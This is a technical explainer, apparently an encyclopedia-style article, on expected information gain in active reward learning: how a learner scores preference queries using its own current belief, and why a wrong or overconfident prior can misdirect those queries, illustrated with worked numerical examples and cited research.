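# Expected information gain in active reward learning: how far to trust estimates computed from the learner's current belief

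## Learning a reward function by asking questions

Active reward learning is a family of methods in which a computer program learns what a person wants by asking questions, choosing each one for how much information the answer is expected to provide. The program tries to find a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour by how well it matches what the person wants. With a good reward function, a robot or software agent can plan behaviour that scores highly. Researchers have applied the approach to robot arms, simulated cars and shopping assistants.

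The program, or learner, is not given the reward function at the start. It keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over candidate reward functions. This belief is called the prior before any questions are answered and the posterior after some are. The learner also uses its belief to choose the next question, and this use causes most of the method's problems.

### Why not write the reward function down

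*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes Alice, who wants a program to buy her plane tickets. She likes cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye, a flight with an overnight leg. Her first reward function only subtracts one point per dollar. When she tests it on a set of flights, the program picks a $6 ticket, but she would rather have the $7 nonstop. She adds a penalty of five points per stop, the program picks the $7 flight, and she thinks she is finished. The program never wrongly picked a red-eye during her tests, so she didn't think to penalise one. Later, when choosing from other flights, it buys a red-eye that she would have paid to avoid.

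Alice tuned her reward function until the behaviour looked right, which guarantees good behaviour only in the situations she checked. An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats the function she wrote as evidence about the one she has in mind. But the method can learn from this only that the nonstop flight was the best of those particular flights. It can't tell how Alice feels about night flights, and Mindermann and colleagues remark that a human who knew only that she dislikes layovers couldn't either.

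Their remedy is for the program to ask Alice to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would lead to a $6 flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. The question is useful because neither is the ticket she would choose freely, so she has to rank options that her own tuning never compared. She picks the reward function that leads to the $8 flight, and the program can infer that she dislikes red-eyes.

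A learner can also find out what someone wants by watching them do the task or having them grade behaviour with a number. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, point out that people often struggle with both, for instance when the task is to steer a robot arm with many joints. Saying which of two behaviours is better is easier, but each answer carries little information. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, put it at no more than one bit per comparison, and note that asking a person for thousands of comparisons is often impractical. Researchers are therefore interested in choosing the comparisons well.

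### Rewards, answers and beliefs in symbols

Much of this literature assumes a linear reward. An engineer lists features of behaviour, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$R_w(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a piece of behaviour (a ticket bought, a path taken by a robot arm), each $\phi_i$ measures one feature of it, and the learner has to find the weights $w$. For Alice, the features are price in dollars, number of stops and whether there is an overnight leg, and their true weights are −1, −5 and −3. The robot tasks in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) use features such as the distance from the robot's hand to a stove and how upright the robot holds a coffee cup.

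A query is a question put to the person, most often which of two behaviours they prefer:

$$Q = \{\xi_1, \xi_2\}$$

Suppose $\xi_1$ is an $8 daytime flight and $\xi_2$ is a $6 red-eye, both nonstop. Under Alice's weights they score −8 and −9, so she prefers the daytime flight by one point.

People make slips, especially between options that are nearly as good as each other. The learner therefore needs an answer model, the assumed probability of each answer given a reward function. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, also called the Boltzmann model:

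$$P(\xi_1 \mid Q, w) = \frac{e^{\beta R_w(\xi_1)}}{e^{\beta R_w(\xi_1)} + e^{\beta R_w(\xi_2)}}$$

The probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the two rewards and the rationality parameter $\beta$, which sets how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), $\beta = 0$ describes someone who behaves at random, and behaviour approaches the optimum as $\beta$ grows without limit. With Alice's one-point gap, her probability of choosing the daytime flight under the model is 50% at $\beta = 0$, 73% at $\beta = 1$ and over 99% at $\beta = 5$.

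Bajgar and colleagues treat $\beta$ as known, as is usual in related work. Mindermann and colleagues warn that $\beta$ may need tuning to the application, because too low a value wastes answers and a high one can lead to overfitting, since the learner then treats each mistaken answer as firm evidence. The scale of $\beta$ is also ambiguous, because doubling every weight and halving $\beta$ leaves all the predictions unchanged. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, leave $\beta$ out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to one, and cap the length of the weight vector at one.

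When an answer $q$ arrives, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

$$b_{\text{new}}(w) = \frac{P(q \mid Q, w)\, b(w)}{\sum_{w'} P(q \mid Q, w')\, b(w')}$$

The learner raises or lowers each candidate's probability according to how likely the answer was under that candidate. Suppose $\beta = 1$, and the learner already knows Alice's weights for price and stops but considers the overnight weight equally likely to be 0 or −3. If the weight is 0, the red-eye is two points better and Alice picks the daytime flight only 12% of the time. If it is −3, she picks the daytime flight 73% of the time. When she picks it, the probability of −3 rises from 50% to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or 86%.

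The remaining quantity is entropy, which measures how uncertain a belief is:

$$H(b) = -\sum_w b(w) \log_2 b(w)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base two. Two equally likely candidates have an entropy of one bit, four have two bits, and a belief that puts all its probability on one candidate has zero. Alice's answer reduces the learner's entropy from 1 bit to 0.58. If she had picked the red-eye, the belief would have shifted toward a weight of 0 and its entropy would have fallen to 0.78 bits. Mindermann and colleagues used a million candidate rewards and a uniform prior in most of their simulations, which gives a starting entropy of just under 20 bits. The learner would therefore need about twenty pairwise questions to settle on one candidate, even if the questions were perfectly chosen and the answers perfectly reliable.

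Low entropy is not the same as good behaviour, and for that researchers use regret: the reward lost by acting on the learned reward function instead of the true one. If $\xi^*$ is the best available behaviour by the true weights $w^*$, and $\hat\xi$ is what the agent does with the weights it has learned, then

$$\text{regret} = R_{w^*}(\xi^*) - R_{w^*}(\hat\xi)$$

An agent that buys Alice the $6 red-eye when the $8 daytime flight is available has a regret of one point, which is worth one dollar to her. Bajgar and colleagues stress that learning more about the reward does not always lead to better actions. For this pair of flights, the daytime ticket is the right one if the overnight penalty is above two points, so a learner that knows this much about the penalty will book correctly even if it is unsure of the exact figure. More questions about the penalty would lower the entropy of the learner's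 belief but leave the regret on this choice at zero.

### The loop

An active learner puts these parts together as follows.

1. Start with a prior over the candidate reward functions.
2. Take a pool of possible queries and give each one a score for how much the answer should teach. The pool can be large. A thousand recorded behaviours make 499,500 pairs.
3. Put the query with the highest score to the person.
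4. Update the belief with Bayes' rule.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new belief, and stop when the budget of questions runs out or further questions no longer seem worth the person's time.

The score in step 2 is usually the expected information gain, which is the average reduction in entropy from a query, computed under the learner's own belief.

The learner in this loop plans only one question ahead. Finding the best whole sequence is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges this and gives a guarantee for the one-step approach. With a finite set of queries and no sampling error, a learner that always picks the query with the most expected information gets at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the information in the best sequence, provided it may ask $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ times as many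 questions. For 90% of the information, that is about 2.3 times as many. But this information is calculated from the learner's own model, so a learner with a badly wrong model could satisfy the guarantee while learning little about the person.

### Where the criterion came from

Scoring a question by its expected information is a much older idea than reward learning. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) used Claude Shannon's work on information to derive a measure of how much information an experiment provides. He was considering experiments meant "to gain knowledge about the world" rather than to reach a decision. The measure accounts for what the experimenter already knows through a prior distribution over the unknown quantities.

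For decades, hardly anyone could compute expected information gain outside simple cases. In their survey *Optimal experimental design*, Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) describe such criteria as largely intractable half a century ago and credit faster computers and better algorithms with making them practical.

In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) applied Lindley's criterion to questions about preference. They showed that predicting which of two items someone prefers is a special case of sorting pairs into two classes, so a method for choosing informative examples for a classifier also chooses informative comparisons. Like Lindley, they argued for an information criterion partly because it does not require knowing in advance what decisions the model will be used for. Bajgar and colleagues identify the drawback of this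 approach, which is that a learner can ask questions whose answers won't change anything it does.

In robotics, Sadigh and colleagues had their system synthesise pairs of trajectories (sequences of states and actions) for a simulated car and ask people to compare them. It learned faster than methods that did not choose their questions. The system maximised volume removal, roughly the share of the belief that the answer is expected to rule out, rather than Lindley's criterion.

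Two years later, Bıyık and colleagues found that volume removal gives the highest score possible for a pairwise query to one that shows the person the same trajectory twice, even though the answer provides no information. Each answer has a probability of one half under every candidate reward, so the formula counts half of the belief as removed whichever answer the person gives. They argue that volume removal had worked in practice because the search for the maximum tended to stop at some other query before reaching it. Expected information gain gives the duplicate query the lowest possible score, zero. It also favours comparisons that the person can answer with confidence, whereas volume removal can lead a robot to ask whether someone would like it to move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Bıyık and colleagues adopted expected information gain for their later work, and Zhou and Bıyık now call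 it the state of the art for reward functions with few parameters.

### The circularity, and three complaints about early queries

Lindley's measure uses a prior, which in the loop above is the learner's current belief. To score a query, the learner must predict the answer, and it has only this belief to predict with. The score therefore depends on the belief that the query should improve.

Alice's two flights show the effect. A learner with even odds on the overnight weight expects her to pick the daytime flight 43% of the time, while the real Alice, at $\beta = 1$, picks it 73% of the time. The learner still ranks the question as worth asking, and the answer will probably move its belief toward the truth. Suppose instead that it starts out 99% sure that she does not mind night flights. Its belief then has only 0.08 bits of entropy, and no query can have a higher expected information gain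 than that. The learner therefore estimates that the question that would expose its mistake is worth almost nothing, and if it is also unsure about some other weight, it will ask about that one first.

The learner can still correct a wrong belief, because Bayes' rule applies to whatever answers come in and can raise the probability of a candidate that starts with a small but non-zero one. But the scores are least dependable when the belief is furthest from the truth, and it is hard to tell from only a few answers whether that is the case.

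When people call an active learner's early queries poor, they may mean any of three faults, which have different remedies: the queries barely beat random ones, a wrong belief misdirects them, or the learner has estimated their scores badly.

Active selection may do little better than random selection even when nothing is broken. At the start, almost any question touches something the learner does not know. Mindermann and colleagues found that active selection mattered more as the questions went on, which they attribute to random queries seldom hitting the little uncertainty that is left late on. A wrong belief cannot account for that pattern, because in their simulations the true reward came from the same uniform distribution as the prior and the simulated person answered with exactly the $\beta$ that the learner assumed. The advantage also varies from task to task. The dissertation *Active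 Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* set out to explain why an earlier attempt, by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, had given mixed results. It concluded that whether active selection improves on random selection depends on two properties that vary strongly with the environment and the task.

A learner can do every calculation correctly and still ask the wrong question because its belief is wrong. Merker and colleagues describe how this happens in robots that form their first belief by watching a person demonstrate the task. Someone carrying a knife across a kitchen may keep it well clear of the stove but pay less attention to how near it passes to other people. The robot's belief reflects that lapse along with everything the person did carefully, so the early queries have to correct the belief before they can help with what the robot still has to learn. A better starting belief reduces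 this problem, but computing the scores more exactly does not.

Bad estimates are a numerical problem. Outside small examples, the learner cannot sum over every candidate reward function, so it works from a sample, and Houlsby and colleagues call it notoriously hard to estimate entropies from samples without bias. Large neural networks make this harder because the learner first needs a fair sample of the networks that fit the answers so far. Zhou and Biyik describe two common shortcuts. The first is to train several networks separately, which takes a lot of computation. The second is to switch off random parts of a single network, which takes little computation, but earlier studies have found that it approximates the posterior poorly.

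## Computing expected information gain, and where the belief enters

The learner could work out a query's expected information gain (EIG) directly, by imagining each possible answer, updating the belief as if that answer had arrived, and averaging the falls in entropy. Many implementations, including the one by Mindermann and colleagues, use a formula that gives the same number without the imagined updates:

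$$\text{EIG}(Q) = H\big(P_b(\cdot \mid Q)\big) - \sum_w b(w)\, H\big(P(\cdot \mid Q, w)\big), \qquad P_b(q \mid Q) = \sum_w b(w)\, P(q \mid Q, w)$$

Here $P_b$ is the learner's prediction of the answer. It averages the answer probabilities under all the candidate rewards, weighted by each candidate's probability in the belief. Its entropy, called the predictive entropy, measures how unsure the learner is about what the person will say. The formula subtracts the expected answer entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answer would still be if the learner knew the reward function, averaged over the candidates.

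Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, explain that the formula favours questions whose answers the learner cannot predict (high predictive entropy) but which the person can answer with confidence (low expected answer entropy). A query therefore scores well when each candidate predicts a clear answer but different candidates predict different answers.

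The belief supplies the probability weights in both parts of the formula, so it determines which disagreements count. Merker and colleagues use this deliberately by building a prior that is flat over the feature weights that a demonstration did not reveal and narrow over the rest. The criterion then directs queries to the unrevealed weights, which works if the narrow part of the prior is right.

### The three-reward example

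Suppose a robot is learning how someone wants it to carry coffee across a kitchen, and it considers three candidate rewards. Reward A favours speed, reward B favours smooth motion, and reward C favours staying away from the stove. The robot can ask two queries, each of which shows a left path and a right path. In query 1, the left path is fast, the right path is smooth, and both pass the stove at the same distance. In query 2, the left path stays well clear of the stove but is slower and jerkier than the right one. The answer model gives these probabilities that the person picks "left":

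| | A is true | B is true | C is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Query 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2 points.

Suppose the learner's belief is 49% on A, 49% on B and 2% on C. For query 1, the learner predicts "left" with probability 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit. The person's answer has 0.47 bits of entropy if their reward is A or B and 1 bit if it is C, so the expected answer entropy is 0.98 × 0.47 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.48 bits. The EIG of query 1 is the difference, 0.52 bits.

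For query 2, the learner predicts "left" with probability 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116, which has an entropy of 0.518 bits. The answer's entropy is 0.469 bits under every candidate, so the EIG is 0.049 bits. The learner asks query 1, whose EIG is more than ten times as high.

With a uniform belief, one third on each candidate, the same calculation gives 0.35 bits for query 1 and 0.48 for query 2. The ranking reverses, although the person, the queries and the answer model are unchanged.

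### Computing the score from a sample

With three candidates the sums can be computed exactly, but most learners have to average over a sample from the belief. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic procedure, nested Monte Carlo estimation, for a learner that asks for demonstrations. The learner draws reward functions from its current belief and simulates several demonstrations under each. For each simulated demonstration, it divides the probability under the reward that generated it by the average probability under all the sampled rewards. The estimate is the mean of the logarithms of these ratios.

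A pairwise query is simpler, because it has only two answers and the learner can sum over them. If $p_i$ is the probability of "left" under the $i$-th of $M$ sampled rewards, and $h$ is the entropy of a two-way choice, then

$$\text{EIG}(Q) \approx h\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_i h(p_i)$$

The same sample of rewards is used for every query in the pool. The estimate is slightly too low on average, because $h$ is concave and error in the predicted probability tends to lower its entropy. This bias shrinks as the sample grows. In the procedure for demonstrations, the amount of computation is a larger concern, and Bajgar, Gould and colleagues reduced it by simulating more demonstrations for the queries that looked most promising. The simpler method needed about twice as many simulated demonstrations to match the result.

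A sample can also miss a candidate. A hundred draws from the 49-49-2 belief contain no C about 13% of the time, and the learner then estimates the value of query 2 as exactly zero. *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (2026) also scores queries with a weighted sample of hypotheses, and describes the criterion as "normative with respect to the current posterior approximation". This means that the highest-scoring query is the best one for the learner's current sample.

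### Why predictive entropy is not enough

Predictive entropy alone takes less computation than EIG and is a common criterion in active learning. Mindermann and colleagues point out that in reward learning it favours queries with noisy answers. Under the uniform belief, the predictive entropy is 1 bit for query 1 and 0.95 for query 2, so a learner that used it alone would ask query 1. EIG is higher for query 2, because part of the uncertainty about the answer to query 1 comes from the possibility that the person has reward C and will answer at random.

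In a longer task, this mistake can stop learning completely. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues tested it in a grid of 36 squares with a known goal worth 100 points. Mud, water and lava carried penalties that the learner had to infer. For each query, the learner chose a starting square and an expert demonstrated the task from there. One corner was a jail that an agent could never leave. All five actions there have the same result, so an expert picks among them at random whatever the penalties are. The predictive entropy is therefore at its maximum of 2.3 bits per step, while the EIG is zero.

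A criterion based on predictive entropy, which Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed in 2023, selected only demonstrations that started in the jail. Bajgar and colleagues repeated the test with 16 runs in their paper on PAC apprenticeship learning. The predictive-entropy learner again queried only the jail and learned nothing useful, while two criteria based on EIG led to an optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions) within ten queries in every run. In a grid with random rewards and no jail, the predictive-entropy learner improved at first but made little progress after about 50 queries. By then it was returning to squares where several actions were about equally good.

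The problem with the jail does not depend on a bad belief. Under every candidate reward, the expert acts at random there, so subtracting the expected answer entropy removes the problem. In the three-reward example, the learner fails even though it uses the right formula and does the arithmetic correctly.

### The score as an average over candidates

To see what the score leaves out, it helps to ask how much an answer teaches when one particular reward $w^*$ is the true one. By Bayes' rule, the answer $q$ changes the log-probability of $w^*$ by

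$$\log_2 \frac{b_{\text{new}}(w^*)}{b(w^*)} = \log_2 \frac{P(q \mid Q, w^*)}{P_b(q \mid Q)}$$

The true reward gains probability when it predicted the answer better than the belief as a whole did. If the answer model describes the person correctly, answers arrive with probabilities $P(q \mid Q, w^*)$, and the average change is

$$G(w^*) = \sum_q P(q \mid Q, w^*) \log_2 \frac{P(q \mid Q, w^*)}{P_b(q \mid Q)}$$

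This is the gain toward the true reward. It is also the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the answers that the true reward implies and the answers that the learner predicts. EIG is the average of this quantity over the candidates, weighted by the belief:

$$\text{EIG}(Q) = \sum_w b(w)\, G(w)$$

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, list this formula among the equivalent definitions of EIG and call it the predictive reading, because it measures how far knowing the unknown quantity would explain the outcome. The belief sets the weight on each possible reward's term in the sum. The true reward's term is what the real person's answers will deliver, but EIG weights it only by the probability that the belief already gives that reward.

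The table gives the terms for the three-reward example, in bits.

| Belief (A, B, C) | Query | Gain if A or B is true | Gain if C is true | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 1 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 2 | 0.002 | 2.35 | 0.049 |
| Uniform | 1 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Uniform | 2 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

If C is true, the learner with the 49-49-2 belief chooses a query that teaches it nothing on average about C and passes over query 2, which would teach it 2.35 bits. Query 2's score includes this gain, but weights it by the 0.02 probability that the learner gives C. The gain therefore adds only 0.02 × 2.35 = 0.047 bits, which is almost all of query 2's score of 0.049 bits.

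A candidate with a small weight can add little to the score of any query. The belief's prediction includes the candidate's prediction with weight $b(w)$, so $G(w)$ is at most $\log_2(1/b(w))$. The score then multiplies $G(w)$ by $b(w)$, so a candidate with a probability of 2% can add at most 0.11 bits, and one with a probability of 0.1% at most 0.01 bits.

However, a KL divergence is never negative, so as long as the true reward is in the candidate set and the answer model is correct, even a badly chosen query does not lower the log-probability of the true reward on average. A wrong belief can still slow learning. Neither the formula nor this guarantee applies when the belief excludes the true reward.

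### How the learner recovers

Suppose C is true and the learner starts from the 49-49-2 belief. It asks query 1, and the person answers at random because they don't care about speed or smoothness. If the answer is "left", A rises to 88% and B falls to 10%. C stays at exactly 2% because "left" had a probability of 0.5 both under C and under the learner's overall belief. If the learner asks again and hears "right", C rises to 5%, because A and B each gave one of the two answers a probability of only 0.1.

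If the answers keep alternating, the scores develop as follows.

| Answers to query 1 so far | Probability of C | EIG of query 1 | EIG of query 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0% | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| left | 2.0% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| left, right | 5.4% | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| left, right, left | 5.4% | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| left, right, left, right | 13.6% | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| left, right, left, right, left | 13.6% | 0.23 | 0.27 |

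The learner asks query 1 five times before query 2 has the higher expected information gain, and five is the maximum in this example. With truly random answers, the learner switches to query 2 after three, four or five, and after about four on average. Switching after three is not a good result, however, because it happens when the first three answers are the same. The learner is then nearly sure of A or of B, so it expects to learn little more from query 1, but its probability for C has fallen to 0.7%.

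If the learner had asked query 2 at the start, a single "left" would have raised the probability of C from 2% to 16%, more than the five answers to query 1 did. Three "left" answers would have raised it to 94%, and a person with reward C gives three in a row 73% of the time. But there is a 10% chance that this person's first answer would have been a mistaken "right", which would have lowered the probability of C to 0.2%.

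Entropy alone is a misleading measure of this progress, because it can rise as the belief becomes more accurate. The first "left" answer to query 2 moves the belief from 49-49-2 to about 42-42-16, which raises its entropy from 1.12 to 1.47 bits even though the true reward is now almost eight times as probable. If C is true, query 2 increases the entropy by 0.3 bits on average. EIG predicts a fall because the learner expects the answer "right", which would reinforce its current belief.

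### In what sense the estimate is right

The formula is still correct. Suppose a thousand people have rewards distributed exactly as the learner believes, so 490 have A, 490 have B and 20 have C. If the learner asks each of them query 1, starting from the same belief each time, it gains an average of 0.53 bits toward the truth from the 980 people with A or B and nothing from the 20 with C. The overall average is 0.52 bits, which is the EIG. This average equals the EIG for every query and every belief, because EIG is defined as the average gain over rewards drawn from the belief.

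Engineers often check the estimates in simulation by drawing the true rewards from the learner's prior. Because the estimates are self-consistent, the realised gains will then match them on average, apart from sampling error, whether or not the prior resembles real people's rewards. The check can reveal bugs in the code and errors in the sampling, but not a prior that gives too little weight to the actual user's reward.

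The same reasoning applies to a whole session. To become certain of the truth, the learner must gain $\log_2(1/b(w^*))$ bits toward it, which is 1.03 bits if the truth is A or B and 5.64 bits if it is C. The average of these under the belief is 1.12 bits, the entropy of the prior. The learner therefore expects to need about one bit in total, but it needs about five times as much if the user's reward is C.

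The decision-theoretic case for EIG rests on the same average. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, showed that choosing an experiment to maximise expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility. Abdulsamad and colleagues give a version of the argument in which the experimenter announces a probability distribution over the unknown quantity and receives a score that depends on the truth. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the score is the log of the probability announced for the true value, and announcing one's actual belief gives the highest expected score. An experiment's value is the expected improvement in this score, which is the EIG.

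Abdulsamad and colleagues conclude that EIG faithfully reflects the anticipated value of an experiment when the assumed answer model is correct for some true value of the unknown. The anticipated value can still differ from the information actually gained. In the three-reward example, the answer model is exactly right and the true reward is among the candidates, but query 1 has an EIG of 0.52 bits and yields no information if the user's reward is C. Bernardo's argument shows that someone who holds the learner's belief should choose the query with the highest EIG, but it doesn't justify the belief itself.

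### How much a small change in belief matters

A belief is never exactly right, so a practical question is how far an error in it moves the scores. For queries with two answers, there is a simple bound. If two beliefs differ by moving a total probability $t$ from some candidates to others, with $t$ at most ½, then the EIG of any query differs by at most

$$t + h(t) \text{ bits}$$

where $h(t) = -t\log_2 t - (1-t)\log_2(1-t)$ is the binary entropy. Two facts give the result. Each candidate's answer entropy lies between 0 and 1 bit, so moving probability $t$ changes the expected answer entropy by at most $t$. The predicted probability of "left" also moves by at most $t$, and a shift of that size changes the entropy of a two-way choice by at most $h(t)$, with the largest change when the prediction starts or ends at certainty.

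The bound is useful only for small errors. Moving 1% of the probability changes a score by at most 0.09 bits, and moving 5% changes it by at most 0.34. Going from the 49-49-2 belief to the uniform one moves 31%, which gives a bound of 1.2 bits. That bound adds no information, because scores always lie between 0 and 1.

Small changes in the belief can still reverse the order of the scores. With 38% on A, 38% on B and 24% on C, query 1 leads by 0.404 bits to 0.402. Moving half a percentage point from each of A and B to C puts query 2 ahead, by 0.412 to 0.398. Near such a tie, the choice of query hardly matters under the learner's belief, but it can matter a great deal for the actual user. At the 38-38-24 belief, a user with reward C supplies 1.18 bits toward the truth on query 2 and none on query 1, while a user with reward A supplies 0.16 bits on query 2 and 0.53 on query 1. The bound limits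 how much the average gain can change, but it doesn't limit the gain for any one reward in the same way.

Statisticians have proved related results for continuous quantities. *Stability estimates for the expected utility in Bayesian optimal experimental design* (2022) bounds the change in EIG when the answer model is slightly wrong and the prior stays fixed. The bound combines KL divergences between the two models with a term that grows as the square root of such a divergence. *Bayesian optimal experimental design with Wasserstein information criteria* (2025) replaces the KL divergence in the criterion itself with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. It gives stability bounds for changes to the prior as well as to the answer model, assuming Gaussian noise and a prior with thin tails. *Beyond Expected Information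 Gain* (2026) derives bounds of both kinds for criteria based on another family of distances, under conditions on the moments of the prior. These results limit how much the scores can change, but when two scores are nearly equal, a small change can still alter the learner's choice.

The score can instead account for uncertainty about the prior. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) scores each experiment by its lowest EIG over all priors within some radius of a reference prior. To make this tractable, it replaces EIG with a linear approximation around the reference, which in the notation used here means keeping each $G(w)$ fixed and changing only the weights. The result differs from the exact worst case by at most the radius, and the difference shrinks with the square of the radius.

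This protects against a query whose score depends on a doubtful assumption, but it works against the learner in the three-reward example. The score of query 2 comes almost entirely from the 2% on C. If the nearby priors include one that drops C, the approximate worst-case score of query 2 falls from 0.049 bits to 0.002, while that of query 1 stays close to half a bit. The cautious learner is even less likely to ask the question that would reveal C, because the method only corrects for overestimating a query's value and this learner had underestimated it.

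### Changing what the information is about

A learner that chooses questions by their EIG about the reward function can ask about details that have no effect on behaviour, so several groups have kept information gain but changed the quantity the learner seeks information about.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a robot that collects food for someone and can ask for a rating of each item. The robot has time for only a short route, and two routes could be the best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so only the ratings of the apple and the corn matter. A learner that tries to learn the whole reward function asks about all four items, while the paper's learner asks only about the apple and the corn.

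Their method draws reward functions from the current belief and finds a good policy for each. It picks the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, then chooses the query with the highest EIG about that difference. In simulated driving and robot-control tasks, the method achieved similar or better performance than earlier methods with significantly fewer queries.

This method also uses the belief to choose which policies to compare. Lindner and colleagues note that resolving the differences between the candidate policies identifies an optimal policy if the candidates include one. Under the 49-49-2 belief, ten draws leave out the policy for C 82% of the time, and no query can then score well for distinguishing it. To save computation, Lindner and colleagues also tested refreshing the candidate policies only at intervals. The policies can then reflect an earlier belief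 that the answers have since corrected.

Bajgar and colleagues seek information about regret. Their criterion, PAC-EIG, compares the policy the agent would follow now with every alternative action in every state. It sorts the regret relative to each alternative into three classes (none, less than a tolerance, or more) and favours demonstrations that should reveal which class applies. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the policy's regret is below a chosen limit with a chosen probability.

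The change of target helped in some tests. In a 10 × 10 grid with random rewards and only two possible starting squares, a version of PAC-EIG that weighted each state by how often the agent would visit it reached zero regret within 50 queries. EIG about the reward and unweighted PAC-EIG both did worse, so the weighting seems to have made the difference. In a grid where the agent could start anywhere, the two kinds of criterion performed about equally well.

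*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer choose how to measure the similarity of two rewards, for instance by whether they rank behaviours in the same order. The learner should then ask the questions that bring its reward closest to the true one by that measure. Since it does not know the true reward, it draws two rewards from the belief it would have after each possible answer and treats one as the true reward. EIG about the reward is a special case that uses a particular measure.

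Ellis and colleagues justify the substitution by observing that the belief will give high probability to the reward that best matches the true one. That is reasonable after many informative answers. At the start, relying on it means assuming what the questions are supposed to establish, and under the 49-49-2 belief, C stands in for the truth only one time in fifty. They found gains of up to 85% over EIG about the reward when the learned reward had to work in a new setting, such as a different robot arm for feeding a patient. Their experiments used an uninformative prior, so they do not test a learner that starts confident and wrong.

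The three-reward example shows when it helps to seek information about the best behaviour instead of the reward. If A, B and C each have a different best behaviour, finding the best behaviour is the same as finding the reward, so the scores are still 0.52 and 0.049. But if A and B share a best path, perhaps because the fastest path available is also the smoothest, telling A from B doesn't help identify the best behaviour. Query 1 then scores zero, and the learner asks query 2 straight away.

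Even in that case, the learner expects only 0.049 bits from the query, because it is still 98% sure that it knows the best path. The PAC condition and the theorems that bound how many demonstrations PAC-EIG needs to meet it use the same probability. If the designer asks for 95% confidence, this learner meets the condition before asking anything, and it carries coffee past the stove for a user with reward C.

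## Choosing the starting belief

In the three-reward example, the learner's problem starts with the 2% probability it gives reward C before asking any questions. An engineer has to set that number or choose a procedure that sets it, and three kinds of prior are common. A flat prior spreads probability evenly over the candidates. A demonstration-based prior comes from applying Bayes' rule to examples of the person doing the task. A shaped prior also starts from evidence, but the engineer adjusts it where the evidence is likely to mislead. The choice matters most when the person will answer only a few questions, because the learner then has little chance to correct a bad prior.

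### What a low starting probability costs

The answer "left" to query 2 has a probability of 0.9 under C and 0.1 under A or B, so each "left" multiplies the odds on C by nine. If the learner starts with probability $p$ on C, the number of "left" answers it needs to reach 90% is

$$n = 1 + \log_9 \frac{1-p}{p}$$

rounded up to a whole number. A mistaken "right" cancels one "left", so a person with reward C has to answer the question $n/0.8$ times on average.

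| Starting probability of C | "Left" answers needed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.02 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 0.0001 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 0 | never enough | never enough |

Lowering the starting probability from 0.02 to 0.0001 reduces it by a factor of 200, but the learner needs only three more favourable answers to compensate. Under Bayes' rule, an unlikely candidate therefore needs few extra answers, as long as its starting probability is not zero and the learner asks a question that can reveal it.

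Starting from the 49-49-2 belief, a learner that maximises EIG delays query 2 by about four queries on average. If it instead starts with probability 0.0001 on C and splits the rest evenly between A and B, a user with reward C has to answer query 1 between 6 and 15 times (between 11 and 12 on average) before the learner first asks query 2. If this user stops after ten questions, there is a 79% chance that the learner has never asked query 2. In this example, overconfidence does much more harm through the choice of questions than through the updating.

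Mixing a little of the flat prior into a confident one gives some protection with little loss. If the engineer multiplies every probability by 0.9 and divides the remaining 10% evenly among the candidates, C's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.033, and C needs three favourable answers instead of six. No candidate loses more than a tenth of its probability, so the loss for any user is at most $\log_2(1/0.9)$, or 0.15 bits. The protection is weaker when there are more candidates, because each gets a smaller share of the 10%, and it doesn't help if the user's reward is outside the candidate set.

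### Flat priors

With a flat prior, the learner needs the same amount of information to become certain of any user's reward, whether the user is typical or unusual. In the three-reward example, that amount is 1.58 bits, which is about half a bit more than under the 49-49-2 belief for the common users and about four bits less for the rare user.

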